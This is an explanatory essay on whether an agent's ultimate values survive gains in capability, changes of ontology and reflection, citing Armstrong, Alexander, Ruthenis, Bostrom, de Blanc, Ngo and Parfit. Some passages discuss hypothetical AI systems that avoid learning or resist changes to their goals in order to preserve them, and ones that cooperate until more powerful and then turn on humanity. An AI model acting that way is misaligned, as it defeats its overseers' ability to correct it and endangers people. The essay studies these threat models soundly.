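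If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which its present, evenly divided values score at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks and the answer is "death", it will also cause three deaths, again worth 1.5. If the answer is "cake", it will bake one cake, which its present values score at 0.5. The two answers are equally likely, so asking is worth (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, and the agent prefers not to ask. But if it scores each result by the values it will have after the answer, asking is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so it prefers to ask.

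An agent that scores results by its later values can still have an incentive to avoid learning. If it already expects the answer to be "cake", asking is worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent, which pursues one utility function before a change and another after it, and gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about. It is indifferent only to the kinds of change its programmers have told it to accept. If such an agent can be very capable, great capability doesn't by itself make an agent defend its criteria.

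### Gandhi and the pills

An agent that judges by its present criteria can still lose them gradually. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines someone offering Mahatma Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, even for $1 million, because he knows people would die if he took it and he doesn't want that.

Then someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. With 99% of his reluctance he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts. The same offer keeps coming. On reflection, the original Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop, because he can't be sure he would remain true to his ideals below 95%.

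But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original reluctance to murder, and he cares slightly less about pacifism. Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, but no more. The one at 95% plans to stop at 90%, and the one at 90% plans to stop at 85%. If each pill removes one hundredth of the original reluctance, then after twenty such rounds he is rampaging through Delhi with $100 million and no reluctance left.

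Each Gandhi chose by his own criteria and thought the price was fair. The first one made a forecasting error, since he considered the effect of five pills but not what the man who had taken them would do next. If he had foreseen the whole series, he would have treated the first pill as the start of a massacre. Better foresight would therefore have helped him, but refusing the first pill would also have meant giving up a harmless million dollars. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could instead swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence. It is arbitrary, but it holds if Gandhi commits himself to it in advance, even though at 95% he will wish he could put it at 90%.

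This can also happen without pills. Alexander describes playing a computer game at midnight when he has work in the morning. Ten more minutes seem well worth the lost sleep, and ten minutes later he makes the same judgement, and so on until sunrise. He says that real slippery slopes resemble Gandhi's if each change in the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. The young man whose elders told him to trust his own judgement was on a slope of this kind.

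Binding oneself in advance is harder for an agent that is about to become much more capable than it is for Gandhi, who has to predict a man very like himself. The agent has to predict the choices of something that reasons better than it does, before it gains the ability that would make the prediction easier.

### The same goal and a different plan

AI safety researchers call one possible jump of this kind the "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's capabilities suddenly soar during training. Ruthenis (2022), in *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, expects many methods of controlling the system to fail at that point, including any that depend on human feedback. But if its designers had already given it a sufficiently safe goal, which Ruthenis admits would be hard, that goal "should persist forever".

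Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but modern people do not make that their aim. Ruthenis argues that what our ancestors themselves valued did survive the development of civilisation, and that people today pursue it as hard as ever and try to protect it from the future. In Ruthenis's view, an AI system would likewise pursue and protect its own goal, though it would have to work out what the goal means in new surroundings. Ruthenis adds that a system no wiser than we are might make mistakes at this stage, such as misunderstanding what it really wants and then making the misunderstanding permanent.

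Several commenters doubted that human values had survived so well. Ruthenis later conceded to one of them that the post had put the claim too strongly, citing shard theory, an account of how human values form. One commenter took the theory to imply that the influences making up a person's values depend heavily on context. Ruthenis thought it suggested that even two people alive today would probably arrive at different utility functions if each combined all their values into one. Ruthenis still thought that stone-age and modern people might agree, after thousands of years of reflection, on what an AI system should do to make all humans happy, but altruistic aliens might agree with them in the same sense. This concession mainly affects the premise that an agent chooses by its ultimate criteria. If a person has many context-dependent values and has never combined them, there may have been no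 single criterion to preserve.

But suppose Ruthenis was right the first time and the goal survives the jump in capability. Critics of such plans reply that the system could keep the same goal and still stop doing what people want, because what people wanted was never the best way to achieve that goal. A commenter on Ruthenis's post likewise warns that an AI system whose aims suit us reasonably well when it has human-level ability may still kill us once it is more powerful.

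Human appetites are a milder example. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this debate, observes that our ancestors could not choose ice cream, video games or hormonal birth control, because none of these existed. The same liking for sweet things that once led people to choose fruit may now lead them to choose ice cream, because they have more options.

The minister could surprise her neighbours in the same way. Suppose a thousand people live in the valley, and 900 would be healthy with the dam and 800 with the solar farm. As an ordinary voter she backed the dam, and so did her neighbours, who want good clinics but also want to stay in their homes. As minister she has the power to move everyone to a city with excellent hospitals, where 950 would be healthy. This is the best option by her criterion, so she orders the move. Her values are the same as before, because she would always have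 ranked the city first if anyone had offered it, but her neighbours think that power has changed them. They could not have learned from the vote on the dam how she differed from them, because the dam was the better option by both her standard and theirs.

Bostrom gives a more extreme case, an AI system whose final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It may cooperate with people as long as cooperation produces the most digits. If it comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour will change at once, though its goal stays the same.

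Concrete preferences can therefore change while the criteria behind them stay the same, because a capability gain brings new information and new options. Some concrete preferences can also outlast those criteria. Bostrom argues that resources and better technology are useful for almost any final goal, so the minister might want a larger budget both before and after their final goal changes from health to rivers.

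### Why assume a fixed goal?

In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the writer known as nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect capable agents to have fixed final goals. Many writers imagine that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human being's, would have a "wrapper", a single fixed goal that directs all its reasoning and planning. Nostalgebraist grants that a system with this structure would resist changes to its goal, but this resistance doesn't explain why it would have the structure in the first place.

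Humans became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper, meaning a fixed goal that directs all their planning. Their goals often change, and they often welcome the change. Nostalgebraist, who sees no single goal directing all their own planning, compares human abilities to tools that people can use for many different goals. The question matters because an AGI without a wrapper might be morally uncertain, as people are, and might listen to arguments about its goals. Nostalgebraist also notes that the question is whether an AGI's preferences must be fixed, not whether they must be consistent. The minister's preferences were consistent on Monday and consistent on Tuesday, but they changed between the two days.

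One reply to nostalgebraist is that an agent may have reasons to welcome a new value. Suppose a woman thinks that she should be kind and should not steal or kill. These values don't help her much when she has to choose between charities, so she considers utilitarianism, the view that she should do whatever produces the most happiness. She finds that it would sometimes require her to steal. She then either limits it to questions that her old values don't answer or modifies it until it no longer conflicts with them. Her old values have therefore helped to shape her new standard. This standard is an ultimate criterion if she comes to hold it for its own sake and not only as a guide to being kind.

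Another reply is that an agent's goals may start out unstable and settle down as it becomes more capable. At each moment, the agent would prefer its current goal to be in charge permanently. For example, a woman called Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things, so once human Alice is strong enough, she will try to chain the werewolf up or cure herself. If neither can defeat the other, each keeps undoing what the other has done. Both may then prefer to become a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. From then on, Alice has as much reason as the minister to protect her criterion, but neither the woman nor the werewolf had that criterion before, and she needed to become more capable to adopt it.

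## When a better picture of the world no longer fits the old criteria

The argument that criteria persist holds only if an agent can still apply its old criterion after learning more. The minister who studied hydrology for ten years could still apply hers, because she learned a great deal about mosquitoes but never had to ask what a healthy person was. Sometimes an agent can't, because new knowledge may remove the things its criterion mentions from its picture of the world, even while giving it no reason to think the criterion was wrong.

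Everyone describes the world in terms of some stock of things and properties, which philosophers call an ontology. The criterion "healthy lives are what matters" needs an ontology that contains people, each with a separate life, who can be well or ill. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out how much ontologies have changed. People once explained disease by curses, later by miasmas, and now explain it by bacteria. They still speak of absolute space and time, but only as an approximation to something more sophisticated. If a person's criterion mentions something that has dropped out of her ontology, she has to work out what it now requires of her. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis.

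### Saved souls and simultaneous beacons

Suppose a missionary ranks futures by the number of souls saved, and then comes to believe there are no souls. Her situation is worse than that of the shopper who heard that the earthquake had destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, because he could still get chocolate elsewhere. She now thinks no possible future contains a saved soul, so her criterion scores every future zero.

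It is consistent to say that her criterion is unchanged and she has only learned that nothing will ever satisfy it. But if souls were all she cared about, she now has no reason to do one thing rather than another. She is more likely to look for something else in her work that she can keep caring about. She has spent years visiting prisoners and sitting with the dying, so she might care about the prisoners' characters or how much the dying suffer.

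Writers disagree about how serious such a loss is. The entry *ontological crisis* in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, uses loss of faith in God as its human example and says that a believer's goals can suddenly seem obsolete or even nonsensical. The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *ontological crisis in humans*, thinks this is a mild case at most, because a world of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter is much like the same world without the gods, and both are very unlike a world of microscopic particles. But a small change in ontology can still greatly change how someone ranks futures. One of Dai's commenters imagines someone who gives avoiding God's displeasure absolute priority over everything else. If this person stops believing in God, concerns that had hardly ever affected their choices now decide all of them.

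A criterion can also turn out to refer to several things at once. Suppose a woman wants two settlements in space to light memorial beacons at the same moment. She wants this for its own sake, and ranks futures by whether it happens. The settlements are 4 light-years apart and at rest relative to each other. She assumes that either the beacons are lit at the same moment or they aren't. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, observers who move relative to one another disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and none of them is mistaken. If the beacons are simultaneous by the settlements' clocks, a traveller who is flying from one settlement towards the other will find that they are separated by

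gap in years = βd / √(1 − β²)

Here β is the traveller's speed as a fraction of the speed of light and d is the distance in light-years. At half the speed of light, the gap is 0.5 × 4 / √0.75, or about 2.3 years.

So "at the same moment" can mean many different relations, one for each state of motion. If most of the mourners live in a fleet travelling at that speed, the woman could time the beacons to be simultaneous for the fleet, but they would then be two years apart by the settlements' clocks. No timing suits everyone, and her criterion doesn't specify whose clocks count. She never had to decide this on Earth, so nothing she had chosen or thought about showed which relation she cared about. Two events on opposite sides of the planet that are simultaneous for people on the ground are less than a ten-millionth of a second apart for a passenger in an airliner.

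Most learning doesn't cause this problem. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong says that there is only one sensible way to extend the concept of a car to a car in a slightly different colour, but that after an extreme change in ontology it can be very unclear what to do. People also value things without knowing what they ultimately consist of. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website that explains ideas in AI and mathematics, considers how to give an AI system a goal about diamonds. Diamonds consist of carbon atoms, whose nuclei have six protons. Protons consist of quarks, which might consist of something unknown. Intuitively, we should be able to tell the system what a carbon atom is without mentioning quarks.

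### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental, and its new model may not refer to them at all. The programmers could instead define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, since the agent will have the same sensors whatever it comes to believe. De Blanc rejects this because the programmers want to control the region's temperature, and the readings are only a proxy for it.

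De Blanc proposes instead to build a map from each state in the new model to states in the old one, and to carry the old utilities across. The map is probabilistic, so a new state can match several old states, with weights that add up to 1:

new utility of a state = Σ (weight on each old state × utility of that old state)

For instance, if a new state matches an old state of utility 1 with weight 0.7 and an old state of utility 0 with weight 0.3, its utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

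De Blanc also suggests how to choose the weights. Each model predicts which state will follow each action and what the agent will then perceive. If the map is good, the agent can use either model to simulate the other. It translates a new state into old ones, predicts an action's effect with the old model, translates the result back with a second map, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and makes similar comparisons for perceptions. De Blanc scores each mismatch with a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

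De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the locations in between look the same. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program matched the two ends to the old ends, the new second location to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle location almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, as one would expect. De Blanc concedes that the agent might conceivably stop one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought.

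The result is less obvious for some other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the same map would give the new second location a utility of 1 and the middle location about 0.5, even though nothing in the old goal implied that partial success was possible.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes the paper as a preliminary attempt. A deeper limitation is that the method chooses a map by how well it preserves predictions and ignores what the agent values. Suppose the missionary's old model has two states for a person, "saved" and "lost", which look the same from outside and never change. Her new model has only one state, "person". If that state matches "saved" with weight p, the mismatch for each action is −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest when p is one half. Everyone would then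 count as half saved, and she would be indifferent between any two futures with the same number of people.

To get a more useful ranking, she has to consider what she thought salvation was. She believed that saved people were good and at peace, so she could match people to "saved" mainly by their character or mainly by their freedom from suffering. The table gives the weights she might choose for two men she knows from the prison. Since "saved" has a utility of 1 and "lost" a utility of 0, the weights are also the new utilities.

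| | Matching by character | Matching by freedom from suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Reformed thief who lives in pain | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Unrepentant thief who lives in comfort | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If she matches by character, she prefers a future with more people like the reformed thief, and might pay for another prison teacher. If she matches by freedom from suffering, she prefers the opposite and might pay for a doctor. Both maps preserve something she believed about the saved. Her old criterion gives her no way to choose between them, because in her old picture the saved were both good and at peace.

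Even after she chooses a map, she has to decide what to do with the weights. A weight of 0.7 doesn't mean that the thief has a 0.7 chance of being saved, since she is sure that nobody has a soul to save. The usual reasons for averaging utilities don't apply here, because they concern uncertain outcomes. She could count anyone with a weight above one half as saved. Ten people with a weight of 0.4 would then count for nothing, and three people with a weight of 0.9 would count for three. If she adds up the weights instead, the ten people come to 4 and the three to 2.7, which reverses the ranking.

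*Natural Latents* (2025) addresses when a translation between concepts must exist. It considers two agents who learn models of the same environment but may explain it with different hidden concepts, and gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concepts are a function of the other's. It also shows that the result holds approximately when the conditions do, and notes that language could hardly work if people's concepts did not largely agree. Such results may explain why "diamond" and "disease" have survived so many changes in scientific theory. But they won't help the missionary if nothing in her new picture of the world corresponds to a soul. Even when a translation exists, a person still has to decide whether to go on valuing what the old word now refers to.

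### Applying the old criterion or adopting a new one

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that learning what things are made of should not, by default, change what people value. For example, people who valued warmth for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that real warmth doesn't exist, and despair. Or they could conclude that warmth has been the motion of particles all along, and keep preferring warm summers to cold winters. The article recommends the second response, which it calls rescuing the utility function.

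Arbital acknowledges that this is a recommendation about what to value and doesn't follow from physics. Someone who no longer cares about warmth and someone who values moving particles are both consistent, and neither wants to become like the other. A confused person who only wants to be consistent therefore has no reason to prefer one to the other. Arbital appeals instead to the intuition that it isn't very sensible to end up valuing nothing.

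Other rescues are more complicated. If people had valued the heat of fireplaces and the heat of chilli peppers as one thing, they would have to decide whether both still counted. Before physicists understood heat, many thought it was a fluid called caloric, and someone might have decided that caloric was what made warmth good. According to Arbital, he can go back to the liking for warmth he had before he adopted the theory, and need not look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Similarly, someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wants, and who no longer believes in God, can mourn, obey the nearest thing to a God that he can find, or return to the moral feelings he had before he explained them by God's will. Arbital favours the last option, but grants that each is internally consistent.

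One way to judge whether a person has applied her old criterion or adopted a new one is to check whether the rankings that the old criterion settled have changed. The people who valued warmth still rank every summer and winter as before, so their criterion is the same in different words. The woman with the beacons also keeps all her earthly rankings, whichever clocks she chooses. But many criteria would have given those rankings, and by choosing one she settles something that her old criterion left open. The missionary used to rank a baptised cheat above an unbaptised saint, and she may have to reverse that ranking whether she now goes by character or by suffering. A mistake about what baptism does could explain why she preferred the cheat, but it doesn't explain why she now cares about character instead of suffering, so she seems to have adopted a new criterion that is partly continuous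 with the old one.

Ngo suggests looking at many such cases and asking how far people's values converge or diverge as their ontologies improve. In one of his examples, an egoist cares only about his own pleasure, and a utilitarian cares about everyone's. Both then accept Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree, so the egoist no longer believes that exactly one future person is him. Ngo thinks a reasonable egoist will begin to care somewhat about the pleasure of anyone who is partly him. The utilitarian's values hardly change, so the two men's values are now more alike.

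Ngo's other example begins with two people who have nearly the same values and both make sacrifices to avoid coercing anyone. Both come to think of themselves as made up of many parts that care about different things, such as career, relationships and morality. This raises the question of whether it is coercion when the moral part makes the others obey by causing strong feelings of guilt. One decides that only coercing other people matters. The other decides that internal coercion matters too, and gives his conscience less power over the rest of him.

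The egoist could instead decide to care only about future people who are at least nine tenths him, and go on ignoring everyone else. Ngo has to call this unreasonable if he wants to predict that the egoist's values will move towards the utilitarian's, and he accepts that his approach depends on what counts as a reasonable reformulation. Without a limit on what is reasonable, people could pretend they had never learned anything and keep using their old values. He says most people would think it irrational to reject the whole idea of a soul and yet claim to still value souls. But standards of reasonableness are defined in terms of beliefs and values, and better theories of the mind may change these concepts too. Ngo is more hopeful that standards of rationality will converge than that moral values will, though he doubts anyone will find a complete account of rationality.

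One reply to Ngo is that real values always survive a change of ontology. Either something in the new ontology corresponds to what the person valued, or she really valued something else that went along with it and still exists. The missionary would have cared about character or suffering all along. This reply has the same weakness as the defence of fixed tastes, because whatever she turns to after losing her belief in souls, one can say that she really valued that. If she had cared about character and suffering equally, or had never distinguished them, there would have been no fact about which one she really valued.

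Dai doubts that people translate their values at all. He contrasts them with a robot that collects loose change around a house and whose goals refer to everyday objects. When a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics, the robot can't find any coins in the model and crashes. People who study physics still value things in terms of themselves, other people and everyday objects, and use physics only to make better predictions. Dai calls this rather clever, because nobody has to work out which movements of particles amount to pain. He doubts that it would still work if people could make many copies of themselves or merge their minds.

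Dai also suggests that there may be no principled way to translate human values, and that nihilism deserves a fairer hearing. One commenter replied that there are too many acceptable translations, not too few. The two views are compatible, because if a dozen translations are acceptable and there is no principled reason to choose one, someone who can't bear arbitrary values will be as unhappy as if there were no acceptable translation.

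The usual examples may make the problem look easier than it is. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers for tending to pick cases where people would find it fairly obvious what to do, and gives an example that its author can't resolve. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) uses the problem against Bostrom's thesis that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Some goals don't fit the physical world coherently, so even if a mind could have such a goal, it might not keep it as it learned more. This is a fair point about whether goals are stable, but Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible.

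### When many values become one

Ngo also describes a change that may happen even if a person's ontology still contains everything she values. *Value systematization* defines this change as learning to treat one's previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader values. Ngo models it on science, where physicists now treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity and biologists explain most animal behaviour by its effect on genetic fitness.

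His main human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, such as that people should be kind and keep their promises, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Other people combine separate worries about rivers, forests and birds into a general concern for the environment. A child who wants to win games may grow into an adult who wants to achieve things on a large scale. People may also extend their concern for themselves and those around them to a much larger group.

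Ngo thinks that people who do this are balancing simplicity against conservatism, meaning preserving the values and goals they already have. Utilitarians give simplicity a lot of weight and accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant. The balance varies between parts of life, since few people feel the need to systematise their taste in food. Values can also become narrower, as when someone who wanted to do good in general gradually comes to care mainly about one cause.

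Systematisation can turn an ultimate criterion into a means. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts to lie whenever lying is useful. He no longer holds honesty as an ultimate criterion, even though it helped lead him to utilitarianism.

One commenter on Ngo's essay objects that a higher-level value need not change the lower ones. If someone values three things for their own sake and finds a simple principle that covers them all, he still values the three things, and the principle is only a convenient summary. For example, an agent that cares only about Alice and Bob may find it useful to improve the whole economy, but it would stop if the economy no longer helped them. The commenter thinks that people sometimes forget this and come to value the summary itself, but that an ideal agent never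 would.

Ngo replies that a higher-level idea often changes how people understand the lower-level ones. Before Darwin, people noticed that animals seemed well fitted to their surroundings, but they mixed this idea up with their religious beliefs. Darwin's theory gave them a clearer concept of fitness, and they realised that the old one didn't quite make sense. Similarly, someone who follows several moral rules may have no settled view about what to do when two of them conflict, or about what counts as a lie. With a broader value, they can answer such questions. If they keep their old rules instead, they have to accept that those rules are unclear in many situations.

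The commenter then imagines someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute, and says she has no reason to want anything else when she learns what the rest of the machine does. Ngo answers that she may change her mind about what counts as the same gear, especially if the gear repairs itself and gradually replaces all its atoms. She might then find it simpler to value "the gear that drives the piston", whichever gear that is. The commenter replies that if her idea of the gear breaks down, this is an ontological crisis and not systematisation. If it doesn't break down but she realises she cares about whatever drives the piston, she has only learned what her values were.

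Ngo ends with a more limited claim, that agents will systematise their values insofar as they value simplicity, or insofar as they have an incomplete ontology and want clear preferences about a wide range of situations. The commenter grants that this could happen, but points out that the desire for simplicity would have to be stronger than the values it replaces, and that having no values would be simplest. Other commenters question whether conflicts between rules call for a broader value, since people often follow whichever rule feels stronger at the time, and can also add exceptions one by one, as chess experts do when they refine their rules of thumb.

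The disagreement therefore depends on whether the person wants simple or complete values for their own sake. If she does, systematisation serves one of her present criteria, and she resembles Bostrom's agent that wants to become compassionate. If she doesn't, the broader principle should remain a summary, and if she starts to value it for itself, her old values gave her no reason for the change.

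### Three ways to repair a cycle

Suppose a voter is choosing between the dam (A), the solar farm (B) and leaving the valley as it is (C). She prefers A to B because the dam's power is steadier, B to C because some power is better than none, and C to A because she hates to see the river disappear. These preferences form a cycle. If she breaks it by dropping just one of them, the other two determine a complete ranking:

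| Comparison she drops | Comparisons she keeps | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A over B, B over C | Dam, solar farm, no change |
| A over B | B over C, C over A | Solar farm, no change, dam |
| B over C | C over A, A over B | No change, dam, solar farm |

She can't call the dropped pair equal. If she still prefers the dam to the solar farm, and the solar farm to no change, she has to prefer the dam to no change. Each repair therefore reverses one comparison, keeps the other two, and puts a different option first. She could also rank all three options equally, but then she would give up all three preferences instead of one.

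So consistency gives her a reason to change her ranking, but no reason to change it in one way rather than another. She could sensibly drop the preference she feels least strongly about, but transitivity doesn't require that, and the rule won't help if the strength of her feelings depends on which pair she has just been thinking about.

Whether her criterion changes depends on how the cycle arose. If she ranks futures by healthy lives and made a mistake in one of her forecasts, correcting the forecast will break the cycle, and she can use the criterion to see which comparison to drop. But if power seemed most important when she compared the dam with the solar farm, and the river when she compared the dam with no change, she may never have had a standard that ranked all three, in which case repairing the cycle gives her one.

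She may also decide to live with the cycle and risk someone exploiting it. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up* questions whether every mind will become an agent with a fixed utility function as it gets more intelligent. The essay suggests that people may sometimes behave like such agents because they have taken the theory as their model, and that other ways of organising a mind might be equally stable. It doesn't describe a proven alternative, and its author says they don't know whether one exists.

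One comment on that essay compares choosing how to live with designing a vase. A designer wants the vase to be light, strong, cheap and beautiful, and can't have all of these at once. The usual method is to decide in advance how much each quality counts and then calculate the best design, but the designer may not know how much strength to give up for beauty until she has held several finished vases. The voter might likewise learn more from a month beside a reservoir and a month beside a wild river than from reviewing her three comparisons.

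## Whether reasoning or experience can give someone new ultimate criteria

Suppose the voter spends a month beside a wild river and comes home valuing it for its own sake. She may say the month taught her what a river is worth, but a sceptic could answer that it only changed her, as a drug might have. Hume's view that reason alone never moves anyone seems to support the sceptic. However, some later philosophers who share much of Hume's outlook think reasoning can do more than he allowed.

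### Reasoning from existing motives

In *Internal and external reasons*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argues that, roughly, someone has a reason to do something if she could come to want to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives she already has. These motives include loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as desires. Motives that rest on false beliefs don't count. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to mix tonic with the petrol in front of him, even if he thinks the petrol is gin.

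Williams thinks deliberation involves much more than finding means to ends. People also work out how to fit their aims together, for example by pursuing one before another, and decide which matters more when they can't have both. They decide what would fulfill a general aim, such as what would make an evening entertaining. And they can imagine a result more vividly, which may make them stop wanting it or start wanting something new.

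Working out what health is might lead the voter to count loneliness as ill health. She would then rank some futures differently, but arguably by a more exact version of her old criterion. If she instead imagines the valley without its river and finds that the loss dismays her, regardless of its effect on anyone's health, she has a concern that she didn't derive from her old one. Williams counts this use of imagination as deliberation too, so on his view reasoning can probably give people new ultimate criteria.

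Reasoning can give someone new ultimate criteria only if it starts from motives they already have. Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His relatives might win him over with a stirring speech, but that wouldn't show that he had a reason to join all along, whatever his motives. Williams argues that to show this, they would have to claim that Owen would want to join if he deliberated correctly. But if he could reach that conclusion from his present motives, he already had a reason of the ordinary kind, and if he couldn't, he has nothing else to deliberate from.

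Williams deliberately leaves it vague how far deliberation can take someone. He sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* traces part of this vagueness to his view that people deliberate by using their imagination rather than by following rules. Williams thinks a good theory should preserve the vagueness, but this means we can't always use his theory to determine whether the voter's month by the river was reasoning or conversion.

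### The man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith builds on Williams's account but expects more from reasoning. For Smith, what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, meaning that she had no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and deliberated correctly. He thinks Williams neglected the most important kind of deliberation, which is looking for a set of desires that support and make sense of one another. Someone may acquire a general desire because it unifies many specific ones, or lose a specific desire because it fits with nothing else she wants.

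Smith also thinks that when people argue about what there is reason to do, they assume that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires. If that assumption is true, anyone with a mistaken ultimate criterion could in principle reason their way out of it. Smith concedes that this convergence isn't guaranteed. If it wouldn't happen, there are no reasons of the kind people were arguing about.

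Parfit's man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday is a test case for both accounts. If he books an operation for a Tuesday, he knows how much it will hurt, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention.

Williams discusses a similar man, who has no interest in getting the medicine he needs. Williams says the man has no reason to take it if his lack of interest doesn't depend on a false belief and no deliberation from his other motives would remove it. But Williams adds that these are strong assumptions, which we seldom know to be true. Parfit's man cares about pain on every other day, so he might begin to care about Tuesday's operation if he imagined it in enough detail. If he imagines it perfectly and still doesn't mind, Williams has to say the man has no reason to avoid it, unless some other motive gives him one.

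On Smith's account, the man should notice that he wants to avoid future pain on every day except Tuesday, and that nothing about Tuesdays explains the exception. Dropping the exception would make his desires more unified, but so would ceasing to care about future pain at all. Smith could answer that ceasing to care would conflict with too many of the man's other desires. That is probably true for most people, but not necessarily for everyone.

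Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, shows that it is not always irrational to care about when a pain happens, even though a pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday. The man's mistake therefore can't simply be that he cares about timing. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Both are very painful, and patients get a drug afterwards that makes them forget. Most people would hope that they had the ten-hour operation yesterday, and few think this is irrational, even though it means more pain in total.

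Parfit also points out that a purely self-interested person can't object to someone's caring less about distant future pain by saying that it will hurt just as much, because other people's pain hurts just as much too. So if Parfit's Tuesday man is irrational, it must be because Tuesday in particular is an arbitrary thing to care about, not because timing can never matter.

Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that what matters to a person depends on their own evaluative attitudes, defended the man in 2009. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, describes the two versions of him she considers. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges the agony, and on Tuesday he regrets it and tries to escape. It is as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday, and his selves from the other six days were plotting against that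 person.

In Street's other version, the man, whom she calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Perhaps through some quirk of evolution, once a week he becomes as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. When we imagine Indy in detail, he seems less irrational. His preferences are stable and fit together, so he appears to be fully coherent and yet to care about something very strange.

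The blog post objects that Indy may not suffer on Tuesdays, in which case he is only avoiding suffering like everyone else. To find out, we could offer him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session would make him believe that it is Wednesday and give him intense suffering, without his usual detachment. The Wednesday session would give him moderate suffering. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, the blog post says, he is as irrational as Parfit's original man.

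This shows that Indy seemed reasonable largely because he was detached. But it doesn't show that a man who chooses Tuesday is incoherent, since he can rank every outcome without any of his preferences conflicting. The blog post appeals to the intuition that he is still irrational, and Street's opponents need some standard of rationality beyond coherence to support that intuition. If there is such a standard and the man could come to follow it by reasoning, then reasoning could change his ultimate criterion. If rationality requires only coherence, he may be able to reason indefinitely and remain indifferent to Tuesdays.

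Lenman (2018) argues in *The Primacy of the Passions* that we can criticise such a man without claiming that he could reason his way out. Lenman thinks values are desires that a person stably endorses on reflection. He would take a pill that cured his short-sightedness if it also removed his weakness for lemonade, but not if it removed his love of Benjamin Britten's operas. Because everyone has conflicting desires, people need reflection to put them in order, and Lenman allows that further reflection might lead him to give up some of his present values. But what counts as better reflection depends on his own values as a whole.

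Lenman adds that when he judges that someone has a reason to avoid future agony, that person's indifference doesn't make the judgement wrong. The judgement expresses Lenman's own values, and it applies to people who don't share them. He may be right about the Tuesday man, but his judgement won't make the man cancel his operation.

### Discovering a moral truth and caring about it

Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. If they are right, the minister might discover that wild rivers are worth more than she thought. But the discovery might not motivate her to protect them.

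Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of an artificial intelligence that wants only to make paperclips. It could know exactly which acts are wrong and still make paperclips, because it doesn't consider wrongness when it chooses. It wouldn't be disagreeing with anyone about morality. Arbital concludes that an argument can be morally valid without persuading every intelligent agent.

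Some writers assume that knowing the truth about value is enough to give someone new ultimate criteria. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay posted online, predicts that a superintelligent machine would recognise objective value and therefore preserve humanity. One of its examples of objective value is the hexagon, which divides a flat surface using less boundary than squares or triangles do. But the machine that wants paperclips could recognise this and use it to design storage for its paperclips. The example doesn't explain why recognising value would change what the machine ultimately wants, and the essay's prediction depends on that change.

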